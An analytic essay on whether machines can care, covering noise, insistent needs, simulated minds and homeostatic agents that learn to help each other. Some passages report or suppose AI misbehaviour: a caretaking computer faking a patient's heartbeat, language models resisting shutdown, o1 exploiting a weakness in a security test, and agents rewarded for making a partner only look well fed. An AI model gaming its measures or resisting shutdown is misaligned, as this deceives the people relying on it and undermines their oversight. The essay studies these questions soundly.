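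Kiefer would say that a program's other goals are part of the same fixed rules. But people have a fixed level too, since nobody can change the laws of chemistry that govern their neurons. Those laws leave open what a person will want, just as a processor's basic instructions leave open which goals a program will have. A program can even use those instructions to rewrite itself. Kiefer is right that a system designed only to maximise one reward will judge every change by that reward, but this is a consequence of that design and doesn't apply to digital computers in general.

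It is also doubtful that caring depends on noise. Suppose two robots choose at random between equally good routes. One gets its random numbers from fluctuations in a circuit, and the other calculates them with a formula whose results pass the same statistical tests. It would be odd if only the first could care where it was going. Kiefer allows that a hardware source of randomness would be only a first step, because in living things the variation runs through the whole system. But he needs to explain why a lot of physical noise would make a difference to caring if a little makes none.

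Living things also work hard to suppress noise. Cells check newly copied DNA for errors and repair most of those they find, and synaptic scaling counteracts random drifts in firing as well as lasting changes. A brain or a computer that used every fluctuation would be useless. Kiefer could reply that brains balance suppressing noise with using it, while digital computers suppress all the noise they can. That seems true, and it may help explain why brains use so little energy.

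Kiefer's view leaves more room for some machines to care than the constitutive claim does. He thinks thermodynamic computers, which use physical noise to represent probabilities, already meet his condition on a small scale. People build, power and repair these computers, so the computers don't maintain themselves. If meeting the condition were enough for a machine to care, something could care without maintaining itself, and the constitutive claim would be false.

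The condition is also very easy to meet. Kiefer counts a growing fire as a minimal form of life, and he accepts that his account makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings. He doesn't consider this a fatal objection, and says that agreement about particular goals needs more than a shared basis for motivation. But caring is usually about particular things. Even if noise were necessary for caring, we would still need to explain why a parent, unlike a fire, can want a child to recover.

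### Needs that are hard to ignore

Brains and computers also differ in what happens when a need goes unmet. In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician Spivak (2026) imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts any detected heartbeat as success. The computer could install a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A nurse who cared about the patient would realise that the detected heartbeat was no longer the patient's and would rush to the bedside. On Spivak's provisional account, caring about something means continuing to respond to its actual condition, even when that requires revising one's measurements and goals.

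This resembles reward hacking, but Spivak explains it by the kind of signal involved and doesn't discuss noise. Feelings bother us until we change something in the world. A hungry man can distract himself for an hour, but the hunger comes back, and eating is the most reliable way to end it. Someone who has put off an important task may wake at night in a cold sweat. Spivak thinks evolution made these signals hard to override.

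Spivak applies this to an AI system that looks after its own servers. Damage to the servers would have to bother the system, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. Tracking their condition accurately would not be enough. He doesn't know how to specify this, but he allows that a computer could in principle do it and bets that people will build such machines.

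This difference seems more relevant to caring than refresh cycles or leaking charge. It determines whether a system returns to a problem when nobody reminds it, and whether it fixes the problem or just silences the warning. But a system can produce a signal that is very hard to ignore without caring about anything. A smoke alarm with a sealed battery and no off switch will sound until the smoke clears, though it doesn't care about the house. People can also override their feelings and still care. A mother with a broken ankle might take painkillers so she can keep looking for her lost child.

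Spivak traces these signals to a long history in which careless organisms died, which fits the developmental claim. This explains how animals acquired the signals, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. If engineers understood how hunger holds an animal's attention, they might build the same mechanism without repeating that history. Spivak seems to allow for this when he hopes to find principles of care, as Turing found principles of computation.

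His account gives less support to the constitutive claim. Some people are born unable to feel pain. They may not notice a burn or a broken bone, and a speaker in *Questioning Computationalism* remarks that they often die before adulthood. Yet their neurons replace ion channels like anyone else's, and their cuts heal. So a body can carry out all its ordinary self-maintenance without producing pain, one of the most insistent felt needs. A girl with this condition can also love her brother and be frightened when he is hurt, although an injury to her own hand doesn't bother her.

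## A simulated person in an overheating computer

Sahil, who writes about AI risk under that name alone, thinks a person copied into a computer would have trouble looking after the computer, much as a girl who can't feel pain may not notice that she has burned her hand. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski discusses this thought experiment in *Questioning Computationalism*. He takes it seriously but rejects much of what Sahil concludes from it.

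A man is lying in bed on a warm night. He kicks off a blanket, opens the window and turns up the air conditioning. Without him knowing, an alien superintelligence scans every molecule of him and his surroundings and starts a perfect simulation of them on its computer. The simulated man feels warm too, so he kicks off a simulated blanket. But opening his simulated window doesn't cool the alien computer. Like computers on Earth, it stops working if it gets too hot, and the simulated man will then stop as well.

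### What the copy's thoughts are about

Sahil attacks an argument that a computer could have a mind like ours. Demski's *What, if not agency?* (2025), an introduction to Sahil's ideas, sets out the argument as follows. A person's beliefs and desires depend only on the computation her brain carries out. A computer could carry out the same computation, so it could have the same beliefs and desires.

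Sahil denies that beliefs and desires depend only on the computation. His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. To look after itself, a system must be able to refer to what keeps it going. In other words, some of its thoughts must be about those things.
2. When the man thinks about his temperature, he refers to the temperature of his body, which has to stay within limits for him to live.
3. The copy carries out the same computation, but its thoughts about temperature refer to its simulated body and not to the computer.
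4. So when a computation moves to a new substrate, its references to the substrate don't move with it.
5. Therefore beliefs and goals are not wholly independent of the substrate.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related point in 1981. He argued that a brain that had always been in a vat, fed artificial signals, couldn't mean real trees by "tree", because nothing had ever connected its word with trees.

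Someone who believes that computers can think could accept Sahil's conclusion and keep most of their view. They can say that beliefs and desires depend on both a computation and whatever it is connected to. On this view, the copy still has desires. It wants to be cooler, as the man does, but its desire is about a different body.

One reader of *Questioning Computationalism* adds that the copy still has a working survival drive. A high enough simulated fever would kill the simulated body, and the copy acts to prevent that. Overheating in the computer could also end its life, but the copy does nothing to regulate that temperature. The man in bed could be in a similar position. If carbon monoxide were leaking into his bedroom, he would keep adjusting his blankets because he can't smell the gas. His ignorance of the leak wouldn't show that he doesn't care about himself.

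### Replacing neurons one at a time

Sahil's argument also bears on an older thought experiment, which Demski attributes to Glymour and Pylyshyn. Engineers replace a woman's neurons one by one with tiny computers, each of which behaves just like the neuron it replaces. A single replacement would surely make no difference to her consciousness. After the last one, a digital computer does everything her brain did. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough for a mind. His critics use this case against him because he can't say which replacement ended her consciousness.

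But suppose the woman falls ill. The devices may need different care from neurons, and a hospital scanner might damage them. If she doesn't know about them, she can't warn her doctors, so she has lost some of her ability to look after her own brain. If she does, she will think and act differently from a woman with ordinary neurons, so the devices no longer do exactly what her neurons would have done.

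This dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims that the replacement would change nothing. It gives Searle little help, though, because a woman can be conscious without knowing what her brain is made of. Most people in history had never heard of neurons. Telling her what it is made of also need not change her much. People with pacemakers learn to keep strong magnets away from their chests and visit a clinic when the battery runs low, but otherwise carry on as before.

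Engineers could also try to avoid the dilemma by making devices that run on blood sugar and tolerate whatever neurons tolerate. The woman would then look after them by eating, whether or not she knew about them. Demski says such a perfect match begins to strain credulity, or at least would take tremendous technological advances. That makes the replacement harder to carry out, but it doesn't show that a successful replacement would destroy her mind.

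### Telling the copy

Demski's main reply is that someone could tell the copy it is simulated. It would then have two ideas of "brain temperature". It would think of its simulated body if you asked how warm it wanted its bedroom, and of the processor if you asked how warm the room containing the computer should be. Demski adds that the copy might discover the truth without being told if the simulation had flaws. Another reader of his essay claims to be preparing for this possibility already, by reasoning about who might be simulating our world and trying to be interesting to them. Nobody can check whether this does any good, but it suggests that a simulated person's thoughts could be about the computer outside.

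The copy would also need a reading of the processor's temperature and some control over the fan. Sahil thinks even this would not be enough, because the copy would lack what he calls integration. When the man in bed is too hot, the heat makes him restless and he pushes the blanket away while half asleep, without consulting a thermometer. The copy would have to keep checking a temperature reading, which wouldn't bother it. In his own posts, Sahil says that being sensitive to something means that its meaningfulness "spurs responsive caring action", and that giving a machine more local information doesn't achieve this.

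Sahil compares integration to making someone fall in love with you, which you can't do just by supplying facts, though it is possible. Demski explains the idea with equilibria in games. For example, you can't work out from first principles which side of the road a country drives on, because its drivers had to settle that among themselves. A mind and its substrate may likewise have to adjust to each other over time. Sahil predicts that someone who downloaded kung fu into his brain without practising it would have sudden kung fu seizures, or feel strangely disconnected from his movements.

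Everyday experience partly supports both men. If a carbon monoxide alarm goes off, the man in bed will probably run outside, even if he has never practised. But many people diagnosed with high blood pressure, which they usually can't feel, stop taking their tablets. So warnings about dangers people can't sense do work, but they work much better when they are loud and the danger is immediate.

Demski points out that people extend their senses by translation, for instance by turning invisible light into colours they can see. Engineers could help the copy in the same way, by making its skin feel hot whenever the processor was hot and having its simulated window control the fan. The copy would then open the window out of habit and cool the computer, without having to learn to care about anything new. Sahil objects that sensors can pass on information but not care. That may be true of a camera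 on a robot, but the copy already minds being hot, so its sensors would only have to pass on information.

An AI system that isn't copied from a person would not inherit this discomfort. For such a system, Demski proposes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The system learns about the world from its observations, while its rewards shape what it pursues, so engineers could reward it for keeping its processor cool. Sahil replies that it is unclear what kind of caring this would produce.

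### People who feel no pain

Sahil also cites people born unable to feel pain. As Demski reports the argument, these people know they need to take care of themselves but can't bring themselves to do it, so they die younger. If so, a system could be highly intelligent and still be bad at protecting itself. Demski wonders whether the problem is simply that these people don't know when something is wrong.

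The medical evidence fits some of Sahil's story. According to Genetics Home Reference's *congenital insensitivity to pain*, repeated injuries often reduce life expectancy. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* says that people with one of the common genetic forms typically have normal intellect but still develop badly damaged joints, so intelligence doesn't make up for the missing pain. But we would also expect this if Demski were right. Someone who can't feel a fracture may walk on it because she doesn't know it is there.

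However, The Conversation's *why don't some people feel pain?* reports that serious accidents are far more of a problem for males with the condition than for females, and that there is a lack of affected males older than 20. Both sexes lack the same signals, so missing information alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps boys are more willing to take risks, and pain would normally restrain them. This suggests that motivation matters as well as information, but it doesn't show that the boys know what to do and can't make themselves do it.

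Teaching seems to help. A specialist quoted by Medical Xpress (2022) says that patients "have to be taught what is innate in others: to protect themselves." Demski can point out that people do learn this, and Sahil that learning it takes a lot of work and many injuries still occur.

The deaths of young children are weaker evidence for either side. The dental case report *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* states that nearly 20 per cent of children with a form of the condition that also prevents sweating once died before the age of three. Earlier diagnosis and close monitoring have since improved survival considerably. But a toddler who can't sweat may die of overheating however much she wants to be cool, and the people who monitor her are giving her care she can't yet give herself.

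Pain asymbolia would be a better comparison. People with this condition recognise pain but aren't bothered by it, so they have the information but lack the motive, like the copy with its temperature reading. The condition usually results from brain damage later in life. The notes to *Questioning Computationalism* treat it as the condition that kills many people before adulthood, but those early deaths are of people who have never felt pain. They are weak evidence of what happens to people who recognise pain but don't mind it.

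### The prediction about AI

Sahil thinks the copy could eventually become integrated with the computer, but he claims this would be difficult. He and Demski disagree mainly about how difficult it would be.

Demski predicts from this that capable self-protection in AI will lag behind other abilities. He accepts that language models already sometimes resist being shut down, but he doesn't expect them to become good at it automatically as they improve at other things. Even a system that was superintelligent in other ways might know how to survive but fail to do it. He says the lag could last for months, years or decades, which makes the prediction hard to refute, though he sees no strong reason to expect a long lag.

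One way to test Sahil's prediction would be to compare how well an AI system maintains a company's servers and its own, when the two tasks are equally difficult. Suppose the system is already good at keeping the company's servers running. We give it a year-long project that will fail if either set of servers breaks down, with the same information and tools for both and no instruction to protect either. If it looks after the company's servers well but neglects its own, that would be evidence for the prediction, while protecting both equally well would be evidence against it.

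Neglect could have other causes, such as developers training the system to accept being shut down. A reader of *What, if not agency?* suggests that language models are willing to be shut down because they are very short-term optimisers and have no long-term goals that survival would serve. If so, self-protection should improve as systems take on longer projects. Sahil would presumably expect some gap to remain even then.

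Apparent success could also be misleading. OpenAI's o1 model once exploited a weakness in the software around a security test. Sahil calls this impressive, but points out that the test was explicitly about exploiting weaknesses. The prompt may therefore have cued the behaviour, and if so, it isn't evidence that the model had a drive of its own. The same caution applies to a system that protects itself only after someone asks it to or gives it a story about a machine fighting for its life.

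A system's efforts are also hard to separate from those of the people around it. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned to keep it available. One reader of *Questioning Computationalism* assumes that this wouldn't satisfy Sahil, and worries that Sahil's side will credit the people involved as long as there are any. Demski has a similar worry, because an AI system that needed nobody would have to replace the whole global economy. He thinks Sahil's view might imply a prediction that could be tested sooner, about Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. But a model could run that business well while ignoring the hardware it ran on, so the result would be only indirect evidence about self-protection.

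Even if Sahil is right, an AI system that is poor at self-protection compared with its other abilities might still protect itself better than people do. Another reader notes that people avoid death rather inconsistently, and that surprisingly few demand research into ageing.

### Caring about a friend or a theorem

All of this concerns whether the copy can care for the computer it runs on. Even if it can't, it could still care about other things.

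Suppose the man has a sick friend called Maya, and the aliens have simulated her too. The copy takes soup to the simulated Maya, and it matters to him whether she gets better. Here too, it is unclear which Maya his thoughts refer to, because his memories come from years with the real one, whom he can no longer help. If he learned the truth, he might worry about both. But he doesn't need to look after the computer to worry about either, just as the original man cared about Maya without thinking about the ion channels in his neurons.

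The problem of reference doesn't even arise for a mathematical question. If the man badly wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, his copy wants to know the same thing, because the answer is the same inside the simulation and outside it.

Once the copy knows about the computer, these concerns also give it a reason to protect the computer, because it can't finish a proof or visit Maya if the processor melts. We would expect this from the instrumental claim. Sahil could answer that someone can have a reason without being moved by it, as the patients who stop taking their tablets show. But people often put up with tedious upkeep for the sake of something else they care about, as a violinist does when she looks after her hands.

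Sahil's argument therefore gives the constitutive claim little support, because it assumes that the copy does care, though about the wrong temperature. Kiefer would reject this assumption because he thinks digital simulations have no real motives. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation can simulate consciousness but can't produce it. Sahil's point about reference doesn't depend on either objection.

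If the copy does care, the constitutive claim can be true only if simulated self-maintenance counts. The copy's simulated cells keep rebuilding their simulated parts, and the simulated man dies if they stop. If this counts as self-maintenance, a programmer could meet the claim's requirement by simulating a metabolism, which many of its defenders would deny. If it doesn't count, the copy cares about Maya even though the aliens do all the work of maintaining the computer it runs on. The developmental claim could still be true, as it could for the woman in intensive care, because the copy's affection for Maya began during the man's life.

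## Simulated agents that must keep themselves alive

Researchers have built simulated agents that use up energy and have to find food in their simulated world. These agents are far simpler than a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a person, which nobody can yet build. Some of the agents resemble Ashby's homeostat, except that they can learn from what worked before.

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning. After each action the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

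### Hunger as a distance

In many such programs, the reward is whatever the programmer wants more of, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive the reward from a body's needs. In their theory of how animals learn, an animal's drive is the distance between its internal state and its setpoints for things like temperature and blood sugar, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces that drive. Others have since used the theory to build artificial agents.

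Suppose an agent regulates only its energy, with a setpoint of 10, and its drive is the square of the distance between its energy level and that setpoint. A meal adds 3 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Energy after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 4 | −3 |

At level 4, the meal is worth 36 − 9 = 27. At level 9, the same meal makes the agent overshoot and brings a penalty of 3. The meal's value depends on the agent's state, whereas a chess program usually gets the same reward for every checkmate.

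Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula that combines several needs. With suitable settings, it also predicts that a shortage of one thing makes other things less rewarding, as when hunger reduces an animal's interest in sex. And it predicts that animals will prefer a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average amount.

They also prove that an agent that gets as much of this reward as possible keeps itself as close to its setpoints as possible. Suppose the agent acts in separate steps, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor g, which is less than 1. If its drive is D₀ at the start, D₁ after one step and so on, its rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, and so on. Discounted and added together, they come to

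total reward = D₀ − (1 − g) × (D₁ + g × D₂ + g² × D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping its later drives low. This works only if later rewards count for less. Suppose one agent eats enough to go from 4 to 7 and then to 10, while another starves from 4 to 1 and then recovers to 10 with one large meal. Without discounting, the first agent gets 27 + 9 = 36 and the second gets −45 + 81 = 36, so starving first doesn't lower the total. If g is 0.9, the first agent gets 35.1 and the second gets 27.9.

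The theory also explains how an agent can act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. The drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise learned to warm itself when it detected the cue, because this kept it closer to its setpoint over the following hours.

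However, an animal's motive doesn't always match its body's need. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste and smell how much a food or drink will reduce their drive. This would explain why they work for saccharin, which contains no energy, much as a bacterium can swim towards a molecule it can't digest.

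A programmer can also give a simulated agent a setpoint that would kill it. If the setpoint were 50 in a world where any level above 20 was fatal, the agent would be rewarded for eating until it died. Natural selection would soon remove an animal with a setpoint like that. So the theory explains how a system can pursue its setpoints, but either evolution or the programmer matches those setpoints to what keeps the system alive.

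### Staying alive to keep moving

An agent can also learn to stay alive without any reward for food or survival. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes the maximum occupancy principle, under which agents try to keep their future actions, and the situations they lead to, as varied as possible. The paper measures variety by entropy, which is highest when an agent chooses evenly among many options. An agent that chooses evenly among nine moves has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. Agents avoid death because a dead agent can only stay where it is, so its entropy is ln 1 = 0 at every step from then on.

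This can make a starving agent's behaviour very predictable. In the simplest version, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(g × V), where V is the total variety the agent can expect after that action. Suppose V is 10 for a step that leads to food and 0 for a step that leads to starvation. If g is 0.9, the agent is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely to take the step that leads to food.

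Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds. In one, an agent lived in four rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It wandered through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and headed straight for food when it was running low. A second agent, which was rewarded for eating, spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers had added enough random moves to make the two agents live equally long. An agent that moved entirely at random soon starved.

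In another world, a mouse had to reach food while avoiding a cat. The maximum-occupancy mouse would lure the cat into chasing it around an obstacle, then reach the food while the cat was out of the way. It ran clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse given a reward of 1 for each step it survived ran clockwise about 90 per cent of the time. The team also simulated a four-legged robot whose run ended if it fell over. It learned to walk, jump and spin, although it was not specifically rewarded for any of these. When the team added an energy level and a food source, the robot went directly to the food and then made random excursions away from it.

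Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the food less reliable. They put it at two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, where either supply could run out and the agent had to visit a supply to check it. Their maximum-occupancy agent could store up to 30 units of energy. It explored when it had more than about 15 and went for food when it had less. They compared it with an agent based on Friston's free energy principle, set to prefer any state to having no energy. When they adjusted that second agent so that the two had similar lifespans, it travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 times for the maximum-occupancy agent.

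Jaeger holds that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, but a maximum-occupancy agent survives in order to keep doing things. Pursuing an aim that doesn't include survival was enough to make these agents protect themselves. This fits the instrumental claim, although we needn't suppose that the agents care about anything.

The aim doesn't produce this behavior alone, because the designers also decided what dead agents can do. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that the pressure to survive comes from how they treat these final states. If a programmer let dead agents choose freely among nine movements, they would have as much variety as living ones, and a hungry agent would have no reason to eat. No one has to specify a rule for a real mouse, which can't move once it has starved. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats maximum occupancy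 and the free energy approach as closely related. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report his view that they differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is implicit or explicit.

### The Self-Preserving Agent

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes another design, the Self-Preserving Agent. The agent has simulated bodily states, such as an energy level, and can get permanently stuck in a state if it fails to carry out the right tasks. It has no reward signal. It calculates how each plan would change its empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence what happens later, and picks the plans that increase it most.

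If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent can reach any of eight rooms when it is well fed but only two when it is hungry. Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits when fed and log₂ 2 = 1 bit when hungry, so a meal that restores its strength adds 2 bits. A meal it doesn't need adds nothing, and a dead agent has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

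Ringstrom's agent also keeps track of its bodily states and possessions separately, without adding them up into one score. In a video game where nobody can carry more than 999 coins, for example, an agent simply rewarded for each coin would keep earning reward after its purse was full. The Self-Preserving Agent can represent the limit and account for the coins it already has when it plans its next task.

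Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle, so it mainly shows that self-preservation doesn't require a reward to maximise. The agent still has a quantity to increase, which Ringstrom chose. The design is close to Guckelsberger and Salge's proposal to ground empowerment in a precarious existence, but they hoped their proposal would also explain how things could be relevant to the agent itself.

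### Mortal agents

All of these designs give the agent a general motive, such as variety or influence. Horibe and Yoshida (2024) object in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* that a researcher who writes "novelty is good" into a program has not created an agent that sets its own goals. They want to give the agent one motive, homeostasis, and let others such as curiosity develop from it. They call this a "mortal agent", though their program, unlike what Hinton's chips learn, could be copied to another computer.

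Horibe and Yoshida's design combines homeostatic reinforcement learning with a neural network that has a memory. At each step the network receives information about the outside world, its last action and its internal state. Earlier work by others had found that similar networks can learn how to learn. They adapt to a new task as though they had a model of their surroundings, though nobody programmed one. Horibe and Yoshida suggest that a mortal agent might build such a model because it helps the agent stay fed, and might become curious for the same reason.

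This idea is attractive and resembles the developmental claim, but Horibe and Yoshida describe only a design and a hypothesis, with no experiment. Even if the agent did become curious, its curiosity might last only as long as exploring helped it find food. Many people stay curious about subjects that will never help them get food, such as dinosaurs, so a good test would be whether the agent kept exploring once its food supply was completely secure.

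Homeostasis may also be no less imposed as a goal than novelty. Horibe and Yoshida themselves classify homeostasis as an extrinsic motivation, because it comes before any goals the agent develops for itself. They could reply that every living thing starts with this goal. That may be a good reason to choose it, but someone still has to write it into the simulation.

### Two agents and one supply of food

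If self-maintenance could give rise to other concerns, concern for others would be one of the most important. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested whether agents that must regulate their own energy learn to help each other. Their *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports the same experiments with an additional test.

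The simplest experiment imitates a study of brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them has any. Yoshida and Man call the simulated agent with food the possessor and the other the partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent eats. The partner can't do anything. The possessor can either eat, which makes its own energy high, or pass the food, which makes the partner's energy high. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

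Yoshida and Man trained the possessor under four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor can see the partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to the possessor's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's state is coupled to the partner's by the formula

drive = possessor's own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

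High energy gives a drive of about 0.05 and low energy a drive of about 3.0, so moving from low to high reduces an agent's drive by about 2.94. Suppose the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy. If the possessor passes the food, it takes a 10 per cent risk of dropping to low energy itself, at an average cost of about 0.29. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return. With coupling, it gains half of 2.94, or about 1.47. (This counts only the next step.)

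The results fit this calculation. Across 20 training runs in each condition, possessors without coupling rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short even when they could see that the partner was starving. Possessors with coupling kept both agents alive for much longer. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food very often, just in case, while those that could see it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

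The possessor failed to help even though the run ended for both agents when the partner collapsed. Feeding the partner would have prolonged the possessor's own run too. But the possessor's reward depended only on changes in its own drive, with no penalty for the end of the run, so the agents were rewarded for regulating their drives rather than for surviving. A maximum-occupancy agent in the same position would presumably have fed the partner, because it would have lost all future variety when the run ended.

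The second experiment made helping harder. The possessor moved along a row of five positions, with the food at the right-hand end and the partner confined to the left. To help, it had to pick up food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. Each agent's energy had a setpoint of 0, fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. The run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. The drive was the square of the energy's distance from the setpoint.

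With a coupling of 0.5, the possessor still puts its own needs ahead of its partner's when the two are equal. If both agents are at −0.4, a meal reduces the eater's drive by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, so the possessor gets a reward of 0.07 (before scaling) for eating and 0.035 for feeding the partner. If the partner is at −0.8 instead, a meal reduces its drive by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. Feeding it then gives the possessor 0.075, slightly more than eating does, ignoring the journey and later effects. The father on the sinking ferry would need a coupling much stronger than 0.5.

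In the third experiment, both agents could move around a two-dimensional field and collect, eat or pass food. Their energy fell by 0.001 per step, and a meal restored 0.3 in the 2024 version and 0.1 in the 2025 version. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and depended on the other to feed it. While both agents could move, each had a 0.05 per cent chance per step of an accident that set its energy to −0.7 and left it immobile. It then had about 300 steps before its energy reached −1 and the run ended.

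In both of these worlds, agents again learned to help only when they were coupled. Yoshida and Man show an example from the field in which a red agent fetches food for an immobile blue one, which can then move again. Either agent in the field might be the next to need rescuing, so both would have done better in the long run by helping each other. The uncoupled agents didn't learn to help, even though they shared a single network and learned from each other's experience.

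### Reading the partner's face

In these experiments, the possessor could read the partner's energy level directly, which no animal can do. Yoshida and Man therefore added a test in 2025 in which the possessor had to infer that level from outward signs.

Each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a small network with fixed random settings computed from the agent's energy level. Both agents had the same network. The possessor had access to its own energy level and expression, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the partner's expression. Similarly, a person who knows what her own face does when she is in pain can recognise the same grimace on a friend.

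Yoshida and Man tested this with the agents from the simplest experiment and with those in the row of five positions. For the row, they reported the average number of steps before a run ended, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sight of the decoded energy level, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
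| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and sight of the decoded energy level | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the setpoint and gets no food reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so possessors without coupling seem to have barely helped it. With coupling and a trained decoder, runs lasted at least six times as long. Whether the possessor saw the raw expression or the decoded energy level made no significant difference.

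Yoshida and Man didn't expect coupling to work with an untrained decoder, but in the row it did, though less well than with a trained one. They suspect this has to do with energy being continuous there, because it didn't happen in the simplest experiment. Perhaps even a random decoder's output sometimes moves in the right direction when the partner eats, which would give the possessor some reward for feeding the partner. So the possessor may not need to decode the partner's state accurately to help, as long as helping tends to be rewarded.

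The method relies on the two agents expressing themselves in the same way. People sometimes mistake a frightened chimpanzee's bared teeth for a smile, and a possessor could similarly misread a partner with a different expression network.

### Where the helping came from

These experiments suggest that having to look after oneself is not enough to produce concern for others. Yoshida and Man say in the 2024 paper that their agents needed some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. The designers supplied it by adding the partner's drive to the formula and choosing its weight of 0.5, so the agents learned only how to help.

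Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues produced a simple form of altruism in a similar way. Their agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The designers included the pet's position in the state, so the agent could gain variety from the pet's movements as well as its own actions. The fence was open about half the time when the pet's movements had no weight. When they had the same weight as the agent's own actions, the agent left it open almost all the time. In both studies, an agent treated another's condition as important because its designers had made that condition part of its score.

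Self-maintenance may still contribute something in these experiments. Yoshida and Man's coupling applies to the partner a measure of need that the possessor already has for itself, and the possessor's decoder learns from its own energy level. Some writers argue that vulnerability could lead a machine to care for others in a similar way. But Yoshida and Man didn't test a possessor whose drive came entirely from the partner's state. In the simplest experiment, such an agent would probably learn to pass the food every time, even though its own energy had no effect on its drive. If so, the helping depends on the coupling and not on the possessor having needs of its own.

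A defender of the developmental claim can point out that natural selection provides something like coupling in animals that raise young. A child was less likely to survive if its parents felt nothing when it cried. Yoshida and Man's agents had no children and no ancestors, so the experiments are little help in judging what a long history of self-maintenance might produce. But they are evidence against the simpler idea that an individual agent will come to care about others just because it has to keep itself fed.

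The coupled possessor may not care about the partner at all. When it uses a decoder, it is rewarded when the partner's estimated drive falls, so it would do equally well if it could make the partner look well fed without feeding it. The father on the ferry wanted his daughter to live, not just to stop worrying about her. These experiments can't distinguish the two motives in the possessor, because it had no way to fake the partner's expression.

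### Is anything at stake?

According to premise 3 of the main argument, a system has something at stake only if its existence depends on its own activity. It is unclear whether an agent with a simulated energy level meets this condition.

One answer is that it doesn't, because the energy level is only a number. The computer uses electricity whether the agent is full or starving. When an agent dies, the program resets the number and starts another run. The network that controlled the agent is still there, and training may have improved it, whereas an animal can't learn from its own death. These agents also don't repair or rebuild anything. Even inside the simulation, a meal refills a store but doesn't become part of a body. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) argues that any theory of agency in reinforcement learning has to start from the thermodynamics of how life began and how it adapts. If that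 is right, giving an agent a simulated energy level isn't enough.

The other answer is that what matters is how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if a decline in its condition makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. This is true of a sick animal, which may be too weak to hunt, and of an agent in the two-dimensional field whose energy falls below −0.7. The simulated agent can lose all its abilities, and its earlier actions help determine whether it does. On this view, the loss counts even though it happens inside a computer, and the overheating simulated man would likewise have something to lose.

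If a programmer changed the word "energy" to "score" and "death" to "game over", and left the rest of the code alone, the agent would behave exactly as before, so the names can't give it a stake. Anyone who thinks the original agent had something at stake must say the same about some characters in arcade games. They can reply that an ordinary score doesn't affect what a character can do, while a score that paralysed the character when it got too low would function as energy. This reply seems fair, but it also implies that the possessor in Yoshida and Man's first two experiments had nothing at stake. Until the run ended, the possessor could pass food or carry it along the row just as well when it was hungry as when it was full.

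The partner in those experiments is even less likely to have anything at stake. It has an energy level and can starve, but it never acts, so its existence doesn't depend on its own activity. In the simplest experiment, it is little more than a record of whether its energy is high or low and for how long, which gives it no more at stake than a countdown timer.

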